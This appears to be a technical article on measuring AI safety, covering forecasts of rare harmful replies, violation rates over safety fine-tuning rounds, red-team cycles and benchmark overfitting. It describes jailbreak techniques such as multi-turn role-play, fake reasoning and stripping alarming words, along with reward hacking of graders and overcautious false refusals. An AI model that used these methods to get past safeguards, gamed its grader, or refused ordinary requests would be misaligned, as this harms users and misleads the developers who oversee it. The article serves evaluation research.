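To test whether a small sample of requests can predict the worst result in a larger one, researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst result among 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

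The same probabilities can be used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among n prompts, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues also tried a case closer to in-domain testing. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast was off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how an assistant behaves in conversation.

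The computation required limits the method. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of giving the same information. A more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku needed at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. In that check, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. The experiments used at most 500,000 prompts, far fewer than a large product receives.

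### New features and changed users

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, only in larger numbers. Deployment simulation depends on much the same assumption, and a new feature can suddenly make it false. If a homework helper gains the ability to send email, no past conversation will contain a request to email a teacher in a parent's name. Williams and colleagues had some success forecasting across releases in the GPT-5 series, but they warn against taking this as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

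Users also adapt what they write to the model they are talking to. Each simulated conversation takes a user's exchange with the old model and adds a single reply from the new one. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, and their later messages will differ from any in the sample. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. For GPT-5.4, though, replies that encouraged emotional reliance were about three times as common as forecast, at 32.1 per 100,000 instead of 10.6. Changes in how people talked to the model might explain part of the difference, as might the faults in the simulated environment.

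The way people use chat models can also change over longer periods. In its account of the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year before. A random sample of conversations from the previous year would have represented that year's use accurately but contained too few of the conversations in which sycophancy did the most harm.

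## Violation rates over repeated rounds of safety fine-tuning

The violation rate tends to fall over repeated rounds of safety fine-tuning. Whether a drop from 20% to 5% means the model has become four times as safe depends mostly on where the test prompts came from and whether anything besides the model changed between the two measurements.

### The steps of one round

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a typical cycle. Microsoft took its Phi-3 family of language models through several rounds of safety fine-tuning, each with five steps.

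1. The training team assembled safety data, partly from public collections and partly to fix specific problems that a red team had reported.
2. They mixed this with general data and fine-tuned the model, first on example replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies.
3. They ran benchmarks on the resulting checkpoints and chose the best ones as release candidates.
4. The red team, which worked independently of the training team, attacked the candidates.
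5. From the benchmark results and the red team's findings, Microsoft identified the weaknesses to address in the next round.

The red team played two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, or disguised the request in an encoding such as base64.

A benchmark used to choose a checkpoint, as in step 3, is no longer a neutral measure of that checkpoint. The red team's findings can also end up in both the training data and the test. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it used these findings to improve its benchmarks and its safety-tuning data. Even if a developer keeps the individual prompts separate, a test built from the same findings will mostly contain the kinds of attack that the training addressed.

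### Series from 2019 to 2024

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied this cycle to a classifier that detects offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them and invited new attacks, for three rounds in all. The share of attempts that got past the classifier fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third.

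The workers wrote new messages each round, so the classifier could not have improved just by memorising old ones. From the second round on, a message had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one, but this extra rule affected fewer than 1% of attempts.

Then the researchers let the workers attack within a conversation, and the task became easier again. The workers' average score, on a scale from 0 to 5, had dropped from 4.56 to 1.6 over the three rounds, and it now rose to 2.89. A message could be harmless alone but insulting in context. For example, one worker answered someone who loved to read by saying that menus don't count. The earlier training had helped, but much of the benefit applied only to single messages.

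The classifier also raised more false alarms. In a separate set of Wikipedia comments, 85% of those the original classifier flagged were offensive, compared with 71% of those flagged after three rounds.

Meta used new attacks to test the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), counting how many prompts each expert could find per hour that made the model break the policy. For the version with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The rate also depends on the attackers, who may get better with practice, which would hide an improvement in the model, or run out of ideas, which would exaggerate one.

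Meta also tracked the share of successful prompts from the previous exercise that no longer worked on a new candidate model. This share helps check that a repair worked, but it will almost always show progress because the earlier model had failed on every one of those prompts.

In *MART* (2023), a language model did the attackers' work, writing new attacks against the current version of a target model, which then trained on safe replies to them. After four rounds, the violation rate had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model (a model that scores replies for use in training), but by only 53.7% according to human graders. About 46% of the original rate remained by the human graders' count, three times the 15% that remained by the reward model's. The attacking model's prompts guided the training in every round, but such a large difference between the two graders is a reason for caution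 regardless of the prompts.

Microsoft measured the combined effect of its rounds of safety fine-tuning by running the Phi-3 models from before and after on prompts its red team had used. The fine-tuned models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft warns that the underlying percentages are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful replies, but this affects both measurements and need not distort the relative fall. A more important limitation is that the same red team's findings had guided the training data. The 75% reduction is therefore good evidence that Microsoft fixed many of the problems its red team had found, but weak evidence about those the team missed.

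Later in 2024, the red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. But a role-playing strategy spread over several messages got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages, including English.

### Automated rounds in 2026

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the reward model along with the chat model. If a reward model gives high scores to some kinds of harmful reply, further training against it will not remove them. The researchers had a language model write attacks by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for a realistic deepfake to educate a jury. Combinations that succeeded came up more often in later attacks. The researchers used the failures to retrain the reward model,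 then used it to train the chat model, the small Qwen3-1.7B.

Before the repair, 63.5% of attacks exposed a weakness in the system; afterward, 4.3% did. The second set of attacks was new, so the system had learned more than the right replies to particular prompts. However, the new attacks came from the same method and the same list of topics and tactics as the training data. These percentages may also include cases in which only the reward model failed, so they are not necessarily the chat model's violation rates.

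Results on two general safety benchmarks support the improvement. The share of unsafe replies fell from 25% to 5% on HarmBench and from 21% to 3% on StrongReject. These relative falls of 80% and 86% are somewhat smaller than the 93% fall in the discovery rate. Three security researchers agreed with the automated grader on at least 96% of a sample of 100 replies, but the sample came from the attacks that supplied the training data. Fiedler's work on exam answers showed that a grader may make different errors on another model's replies.

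*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the entire cycle. In each round, three attack programs turn harmful requests into attacks on the current model. The requests come from the training half of WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. The system then trains candidate models on the successful attacks in several different ways, and normally keeps the one that improves most on 128 requests set aside from that same half. It rejects any candidate that scores more than three percentage points below the original model at following instructions or at answering harmless requests. The process ends when no candidate passes, which happened after one to three successful rounds.

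The table gives violation rates, in per cent, before the first round and after the last. The final column is the share of harmless requests that the model fully or partly refused on XSTest, a test of false refusals.

| Model (successful rounds) | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (2) | 11.05, 0.45 | 3.75, 0 | 72, 4 | 80.5, 17.0 | 4.0, 1.2 |
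| Ministral-3-14B (2) | 85.15, 2.60 | 53.5, 3.0 | 98, 18 | 100, 27.7 | 4.0, 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (3) | 35.15, 0.70 | 33.25, 2.0 | 100, 0 | 98.7, 37.7 | 3.6, 1.6 |
| Safin-1 (1) | 2.10, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.25 | 82, 6 | 64.8, 43.4 | 11.6, 14.4 |

The WildJailbreak results come from a separate test half, but its prompts are of the same kind as the training prompts. X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several messages, is more informative because it was not among the three programs that supplied the training data. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%, which is good evidence that repeated rounds can improve behaviour under attacks the model has not trained on. The attack still succeeded with nearly a third of the harmful goals, though its success rates against four leading commercial and open models were higher, at 57% to 85%.

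H-CoT, which inserts fake reasoning to get the model to ignore its safety rules, is weaker evidence. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they used the H-CoT prompts and some of the XSTest prompts to help choose between candidates. In Qwen's last round, they chose a checkpoint that failed on 4% of the 50 H-CoT prompts, which is also the published result, over a later one that failed on 8%. That is a difference of two prompts, which could easily be chance.

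In the same round, progress was uneven between the published points. A model trained on about 1,000 examples in a trial run failed on 16% of the H-CoT prompts, but a model trained on about 4,000 examples in a longer run failed on 26%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 4%. A series that includes only the accepted models omits these intermediate results, so progress looks much smoother than it was.

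The grader in these tests scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a violation. A reply with explicitly prohibited content could therefore score 4 and count as safe because it did not quite give the user what they wanted. Training that moved replies from 5 to 4 would have reduced the violation rate without making the replies acceptable. This is probably not the main reason the rate fell, since the reinforcement learning rewarded replies to harmful requests only if they scored 3 or lower. Publishing the share of replies at each score would show whether replies mostly moved from 5 to 4.

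Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safin-1.5* (2026) applies the same process to a redesigned version of Safin-1. The new design moves knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks into parts of the network that the developer can delete before release. Compared with Safin-1, the finished model's violation rate fell from 82% to 14% on H-CoT and from 64.8% to 32.1% on X-Teaming. It rose from 0.25% to 1.25% on HarmBench, but that increase is from one failure in 400 to five and could be chance. The developer again used prompts from WildJailbreak, H-CoT and XSTest to choose between candidates, so HarmBench and X-Teaming are the more independent tests.

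The apparent increase in false refusals depends heavily on the starting point. The rate rose only from 11.6% for Safin-1 to 13.2% for Safin-1.5, but the redesigned model's rate was 4.8% before the safety rounds, which nearly tripled it. A limit of three percentage points on the increase over that model, measured on the full test, would have ruled out the final version.

### Diminishing gains and false refusals

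Few developers publish violation rates for every round. In the published series, the rate falls steeply at first and then levels off. The share of attempts that succeeded against Dinan and colleagues' classifier fell by 43 percentage points between the first two rounds and by 13 between the next two. Adding training data had a similar effect in experiments by Liang and colleagues, where the first 2,000 examples raised the share of safe replies on HarmBench from 75% to 91% and the next 2,000 raised it to 95%.

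One likely reason for the slowdown is that attackers find the most common weaknesses first. But a low rate also has less room to fall. The two drops in the classifier's series were 58% and 41% in relative terms, a much milder slowdown than in percentage points. A flat curve may also mean that the attackers have exhausted one method. The crowdworkers, for example, succeeded again when they used conversations.

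Liang and colleagues found that the failures left after their repair were mostly ambiguous cases, and they argue that eliminating these would make the model too cautious. They did not test this with a further round, but another of their experiments shows how the problem can arise. Their usual training data includes harmless requests that sound harmful, so that the model learns to answer them. Leaving these requests out cut unsafe replies on StrongReject from 3% to 1%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who measured only violations, but it also raised false refusals from 10% to 19%.

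Safety training often increases false refusals, but not always. Two of the four models in the ReSI experiments ended with fewer false refusals than they started with. Microsoft found that models that refused more harmful requests on XSTest usually refused more harmless ones too, but models with similar refusal rates on harmful requests sometimes differed widely on harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful requests and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 82% and 2.4%.

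*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest published series of false-refusal rates. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The test prompts were separate from the training prompts. On prompts from internal testing, the model wrongly refused 17.0% of requests at version 4. The rate rose to 29.0% at version 5, then fell to 23.6% at version 6, 16.8% at version 10 and 14.6% at version 15. These figures are from the appendix. The main text gives a peak above 30% and a final rate of about 20%, but the 25.5% improvement it reports matches the lower appendix figures. On prompts from real users, false refusals fell from 48.8% at version 9 to 20.4% at version 15.

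Nie and colleagues attribute such peaks to over-cautious safety tuning, which later versions corrected. In their appendix, they track dozens of measures, including emoji use and mathematics scores, but not the rate of safety violations. Meta released only models that passed an automated safety evaluation and a red-team review, but a pass doesn't show how close a model came to failing. The published data therefore can't show whether the extra caution in version 5 prevented any harm, or whether some violations returned as refusals fell.

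"Instruction violations", which are easy to mistake for safety violations, are replies that break the instructions for a character, for example by using the wrong tone. They include refusals to discuss appropriate topics, so an over-cautious model can have more of them. The rate fell from 26.6% at version 2 to 5.8% at version 8, interrupted by a rise from 17.9% to 22.2% at version 5, when false refusals peaked. On a broader set of prompts, it fell only from about 27% to 16%.

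### Reasons for a falling violation rate

A developer may see the measured rate fall for any of these reasons, or for several at once:

- The model gives safer replies to new prompts of the same kind.
- The model refuses more requests, including harmless ones.
- The policy has become more permissive, or a new grader flags fewer replies.
- The model has memorised the test prompts or learned from close copies of them.
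- The test consists of prompts on which an earlier model failed.

It is hard to keep the policy and the grader the same over many rounds, because products change and developers correct mistakes in their tests. As the product developed, Nie and colleagues changed the questions they asked annotators and added and dropped automatic measures, though they asked about false refusals throughout. OpenAI has warned against comparing scores across its system cards for similar reasons.

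Even a reasonable policy change can lower the measured violation rate without any change in the model's behavior. Suppose an old model breaks the policy on 60 of 1,000 prompts, and 25 of those replies are translations of hateful text. If the company decides to allow such translations, as OpenAI does, a new model that behaves the same way will have 35 violations, an apparent fall of 42%. A stricter policy would raise the count and could hide a real improvement.

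### Tests built from an older model's failures

The bias from choosing test prompts on which an earlier model failed can be large. Suppose that models A and B are tested on the same 100,000 conversations. Each breaks the policy in 2,000 of them, including 1,000 in which both fail. On a benchmark built from A's failures, A has a violation rate of 100% and B has a rate of 50%. If B is the newer model, the developer appears to have halved the violation rate, although the two models are equally safe. A benchmark built from B's failures would give the opposite result.

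B's rate on this benchmark is the share of A's failures that B shares:

P(B fails | A fails) = P(both fail) / P(A fails) = 1% / 2% = 50%

B's other failures do not affect its score. B could fail in 10% of all conversations, five times as often as A, and still score 50% as long as both models failed in the same 1%.

Dinan and colleagues scored each version of their classifier on the messages from each round, using a scale where 100 is perfect. On the round 3 messages, the version with two rounds of training scored 0, while the older version with only one round scored 32. The newer version was better, though someone who saw only these scores would have chosen the older one. The newer version scored 79 on the round 1 messages, compared with 72 for the older one, and the crowdworkers had found it harder to fool. It scored 0 on the round 3 messages because only messages that had fooled it could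 enter that set, which the researchers note was by design.

Random variation in chat models' replies adds to the bias. If A gives a bad reply to each of the chosen prompts only half the time, running A on them again will give a violation rate of about 50%, so the rate appears to halve without any training. This is a practical concern because safety labels often changed between runs of the same model in Larsen's experiments. The developer should therefore compare B with a fresh run of A, not with the 100% that the selection guaranteed.

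Pooling both models' failures removes the advantage either has over the other. In the example, the pooled set has 3,000 conversations, and each model fails on 2,000 of them, or 67%. If B instead fails in 10% of all conversations, the pooled set has 11,000, and the rates are 18% for A and 91% for B, so A is correctly ranked as safer. But a third model, C, whose failures are not in the pool, would still have an advantage over both. A new release is usually in the same position as C when a developer tests it on hard cases from its predecessors. Adding the new model's failures and rebuilding the set for each release would correct this, but the scores would no longer form a single series.

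### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A developer who has kept the old model can learn more by retesting it alongside the new one than by comparing the new result with an old published score. Both models should run with the same settings, and the grader should not know which model wrote each reply.

| Explanation to test | Comparison |
|---|---|
| More refusals | Give both models harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones |
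| Changed policy or grader | Apply the current policy and grader to the old model's saved replies |
| Prompts chosen from old failures | Run both models on a random sample of new conversations |
| Memorised prompts | Collect new failures of the old model, and compare the new model's results on these and on the original set |

The last comparison works because both sets have the same selection bias. Suppose B has a violation rate of 10% on the original set of A's failures, which the developer also used for training, and 50% on a new set of A's failures from conversations that never entered the training data. Selection can't explain the difference, so B probably learned the original prompts or something very close to them.

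A random sample of new conversations is the most direct way to measure safety in ordinary use, but it has to be large. When both models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails provide evidence of a difference. Suppose the old model fails on 20 prompts and the new one on 10, including 5 on which both fail. That leaves 15 prompts on which only the old model fails and 5 on which only the new one does. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the result is moderately good evidence of an improvement. If the old model's violation rate were 0.1%, finding its 20 failures would take about 20,000 conversations.

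To test how the models respond to users who try to get harmful output, the developer can instead have red-teamers attack the old and new models in random order, without telling them which is which. Practice and fatigue would then affect both models about equally, which would remove the uncertainty in Meta's count of successful prompts per hour. Among the series here, the X-Teaming results come closest to this comparison, because the same program attacked each model before and after training, with the same limits on the number of plans and messages, and fatigue or boredom could not affect its attacks.

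## Overfitting to the benchmark

Premise 4 is that the developer has not fitted the model to the test. If the violation rate falls from 10% to 2% on the benchmark, the developer needs to know whether it fell as much on prompts that the benchmark doesn't contain. The shortfall is the amount of overfitting:

overfitting = (fall in the violation rate on the benchmark) − (fall on new prompts of the same kind)

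The words "of the same kind" matter because safety fine-tuning can also produce a real but narrow improvement. Suppose a tutoring app's old model broke the policy on 10% of prompts, regardless of their source. The table gives the violation rates of three possible replacements.

| Model | Benchmark prompts | New prompts from the tutoring app | Prompts from other applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the test | 0% | 10% | 10% |
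| Improved only at tutoring | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Improved everywhere | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The model that improved only at tutoring has not overfitted. The tutoring company can rely on its score, although the score would mislead a company that wanted to use the model as a companion character.

The model that memorised the test has learned one refusal for each test prompt and is otherwise unchanged. It has the best score of the three, but its users are no safer than before. Such a model would get full marks on many safety tests, including what Fraser and colleagues call "refusal benchmarks". These are sets of harmful questions to which a refusal is the only safe response, such as a published set of harmful medical requests. Counting false refusals wouldn't expose the problem either, because the model answers harmless requests exactly as the original did. Only testing it on new harmful prompts would.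 Real models seldom memorise a test so neatly, but a developer can produce part of the same effect in several ways, often unintentionally.

### Test prompts in the training data

The simplest way to overfit to a benchmark is to train on it. A web crawl may pick up a public benchmark, or an engineer may copy failures from the last test report into the next round's training data. Paraphrases of test items do similar damage and are harder to find, since a search for exact matches misses them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that nothing a developer normally measures during training reveals the overlap. The training error falls and the benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model had improved. Detecting the problem requires test items from outside the training process, such as withheld variants of the benchmark or a set that the developer writes after collecting the training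 data.

The clearest recent evidence of leaked test items comes from capability benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to chat. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same tests, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them, and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The average for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell by only 1.5 points.

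The adjusted score probably understates the model's ability, because the model could have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But the method counts only word-for-word matches, so it misses paraphrases. None of the 20 benchmarks tests safety. A private set of in-domain prompts can't leak through the web, so the greater risk is probably that an engineer copies failures into the training data.

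The evidence of overfitting to safety benchmarks is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that public prompts in the training data may explain the drops.

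But the new prompts weren't just new versions of the public ones. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets too much through would do worse on the new set even if it had never seen the old one. Many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as research or business, which may make them harder to detect. Granite's small drop shows that not every guardrail did much worse on the new set. Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop still doesn't measure memorisation, because that would require new prompts of the same kind as the public ones.

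### Training on the same source of prompts

A developer can keep every test prompt out of the training data and still train on very similar prompts. Suppose a contractor writes 2,000 prompts and the developer randomly assigns half to training and half to testing. Both halves will share the contractor's favourite scenarios and phrasing, and the model may learn to handle the contractor's prompts better than those of real users.

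*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without training on its items. To look for it, the researchers ran two models on 89 well-known programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Drops of this size could occur because the models were fitted to the familiar tasks or because the altered tasks were harder, and the comparison includes no model known never to have trained on similar material.

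Nie and colleagues measured more cleanly how well training on one batch of data carries over to the next. For Meta's character chats, they trained reward models to predict which of two replies an annotator would prefer, and added new batches of data between September and December 2024. The September model predicted 72.5% of preferences correctly in the September batch, but only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% in the next three, where guessing would give 50%. Where annotators had chatted with the characters in real time, its accuracy on later batches was between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the same as guessing. All the batches came from the same product and the annotation guidelines hardly changed, yet a test set made from the September batch would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy in October. However, these models predict which replies people find engaging, and tastes in conversation may change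 faster than the kinds of harm a policy forbids.

Safety fine-tuning can carry over better than this. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the average success rate of an unfamiliar attack program fell by 63%, while the average violation rate on new prompts similar to the training prompts fell by 97%. Part of the improvement was therefore narrow, but the smaller drop does not indicate overfitting as defined here, because the unfamiliar program's attacks were of a different kind.

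### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Even a developer whose training data has nothing in common with the benchmark can fit the model to it, by choosing among many checkpoints. Suppose that a training run produces 50 checkpoints, that each has a true violation rate of 5%, and that the developer tests them all on 500 prompts. A checkpoint will break the policy on 25 prompts on average, but the count varies by chance. The standard error of each measured rate is

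√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.97 percentage points

The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard errors below the mean. The best checkpoint's expected score is therefore about

5% − 2.25 × 0.97% ≈ 2.8%

(The exact distribution of the counts gives 2.9%.) A developer who publishes this score appears to have nearly halved the violation rate, although all 50 checkpoints are equally safe. On 500 new prompts, the best-scoring checkpoint's expected violation rate is 5% again.

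The calculation assumes that the scores are independent. But all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, and checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimated this correlation for one family of models on a general-knowledge test. It was 0.46 when the calculation treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when it treated whole subjects that way. With those correlations, the best of the 50 checkpoints would score about 3.4% or 4.4% instead of 2.8%. An outsider who sees only the winning score doesn't know the correlation or the number of candidates, and so can't correct for the selection.

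Choosing a checkpoint by score is worthwhile when the checkpoints' true rates differ. If those rates were spread around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chosen checkpoint would score around 2% and have a true rate a little above 3%. The choice would make the product safer, but only by about half the measured improvement.

Companies choose among many candidates in this way. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, on a platform where users compare models' replies, and released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by such comparisons. Testing 20 variants in private raised the best score by about 50 points, from a family average of 1,200. Part of this gain came from differences in skill among the simulated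 variants rather than luck.

Those cases concern popularity, but Microsoft also used benchmarks to choose checkpoints in its Phi-3 safety rounds. A developer can correct for overfitting by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts, testing it once on another, and publishing the second result. This takes few resources compared with the rest of safety fine-tuning.

### Alarming words

A model can learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains a word or phrase such as "steal" or "without getting caught", whatever the user wants. If the test prompts are full of such language, the model will score well. But people with harmful aims often word their requests more discreetly, and innocent people often use alarming words.

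In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on alarming wording. They removed this wording while keeping the harmful aim, and gave both versions of the requests to ten models. They also tested the procedure on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop it. The table shows the average share of requests that succeeded.

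| Benchmark | Original wording | Without the alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The difference in scoring doesn't explain the increase, because the criterion was stricter for reworded requests. A reply to a reworded request had to be both unsafe and usable in practice to count as a success, while a reply to an original request only had to be unsafe.

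These results are strong evidence that a low violation rate on the original prompts is a poor guide to how a model responds to users who disguise what they want. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the rewording changed more than the alarming phrases, and the models may have missed the harmful aim for other reasons. It is also unclear how much of this weakness is due to overfitting. Because all ten models had it, Golchin and Wetter infer that companies' internal safety training relies on similar phrases, but they did not examine any company's training data.

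Golchin and Wetter also found that, by their measure of similarity, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts closely match at least one other. With a slightly looser standard, only 207 distinct requests remained. The benchmark therefore provides much less evidence than 520 distinct prompts would, and a model that has learned to refuse one request will often get credit for several.

In-domain prompts from production traffic are less likely than staff-written "harmful" prompts to let a model pass by reacting only to alarming words, since users write them for their own purposes. A developer can check for this problem by adding harmful prompts in ordinary language and harmless ones that contain alarming words. A model that reacted only to alarming words would also do badly on conversations in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on such conversations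 about self-harm and violence, and reported significant gains.

### The grader's preferences

A model that has learned which answers the grader scores highly may keep its good score on new prompts if the grader stays the same. NIST describes the general problem, called reward hacking, as training that leads a model to an unintended solution with a high reward. The developer has to change the grader as well as the prompts to detect this kind of overfitting.

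Answer length is a simple example, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the items in a HealthBench rubric. To correct for this, OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The correction reverses the order of two models. GPT-5.5 falls from 58.4 to 56.5, while GPT-6 Astra rises from 56.9 to 58.3. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 learned to write long answers to raise its score, but it shows how a model could gain points that way. A safety grader might similarly give too much credit for disclaimers or helpline numbers, and training against it could teach a model to attach them to bad advice.

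Version 12 of Meta's character model is the best-documented failure of this kind. Nie and colleagues compare each version with the previous one by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher. On prompts from users, successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on those prompts but 43.7% on prompts from internal testing.

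Meta then tried version 12 on randomly chosen users for a week. Breadth of engagement, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, rose by only 0.05%. Depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which may be one of the traits that the reward model scored too highly.

Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Keeping the evaluation conversations completely separate from the training conversations had not prevented this failure. The researchers now aim for a win rate of about 60%, and treat a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between user and internal prompts, as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again.

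This is only an analogy for safety. Meta was trying to increase engagement, which it could measure directly within a week, whereas a serious violation may be too rare to appear in a week's trial. The 65% limit also comes from a handful of releases of one product. But a very similar warning sign appeared in the MART safety experiments, where violations fell much more according to the reward model than according to human graders. A developer can look for such gaps by scoring each new model with a second grader that was not used in training.

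### What reusing a test set does

A careful developer never trains on the held-out set, but usually checks the results on it after each round and keeps only the changes that helped. Each of these decisions makes the next model depend a little more on the held-out prompts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a classifier can overfit to a held-out set even when that set is used only to choose attributes. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right about new examples more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst found the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It was right about more than 63% of the held-out examples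 but only 50% of fresh ones.

Their remedy is an algorithm that controls access to the held-out set. The analyst submits a measurement made on the training data, such as a model's violation rate. If the held-out value is close, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little, the number of checks the analyst can make grows exponentially with the size of the set. But the number of these that can uncover overfitting grows only with about the square of its size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes. In the random-label experiment, the algorithm eliminated the false 63%, although the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires.

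Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for public competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

On a leaderboard that publishes precise scores, the error in those scores can reach the order of √(k/n) after k submissions on a test set of n examples. An entrant can exploit this by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers get a good public score, but the same method would do no better than chance on new questions.

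When Blum and Hardt applied their rule to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on judging photographs, however, the ranking hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that people who adopt a change only when it clearly beats their previous best are already following the rule, even unknowingly, which should encourage safety teams. The practical version of the rule uses a margin of about one standard error of the difference between the two models.

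Most safety benchmarks are so small that the formal guarantee is nearly useless. For 50 submissions and 500 prompts, the theorem limits the error only to about 40 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Limiting it to one point would take tens of millions of prompts. These figures allow for the worst possible sequence of submissions, and real errors are usually much smaller. Even so, 500 fresh prompts, used once, would measure a violation rate of 5% to within about two points, and collecting them is usually more worthwhile than restricting access to an old set.

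The guarantees also have conditions that safety work often breaks. Both methods assume that the test examples are a random sample of the cases the claim is about, which rules out sets built from an older model's failures. They also assume that nobody sees the held-out examples except through the algorithm, but safety teams routinely read the prompts that a model failed to fix the problem. The methods don't protect against a bad grader, because they only guarantee an accurate estimate of the grader's verdicts. If several teams have separate access, each can gather its own information about the test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that under the Ladder rule the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

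### Sealed and refreshed prompts

MLCommons keeps the official prompts of its AILuminate benchmark secret. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the test required, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and the official one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 prompts for each. Developers may use an offline practice version while they train a model. An online version scores replies with the same private evaluator as the official test, but developers can't publish those results under the MLCommons name.

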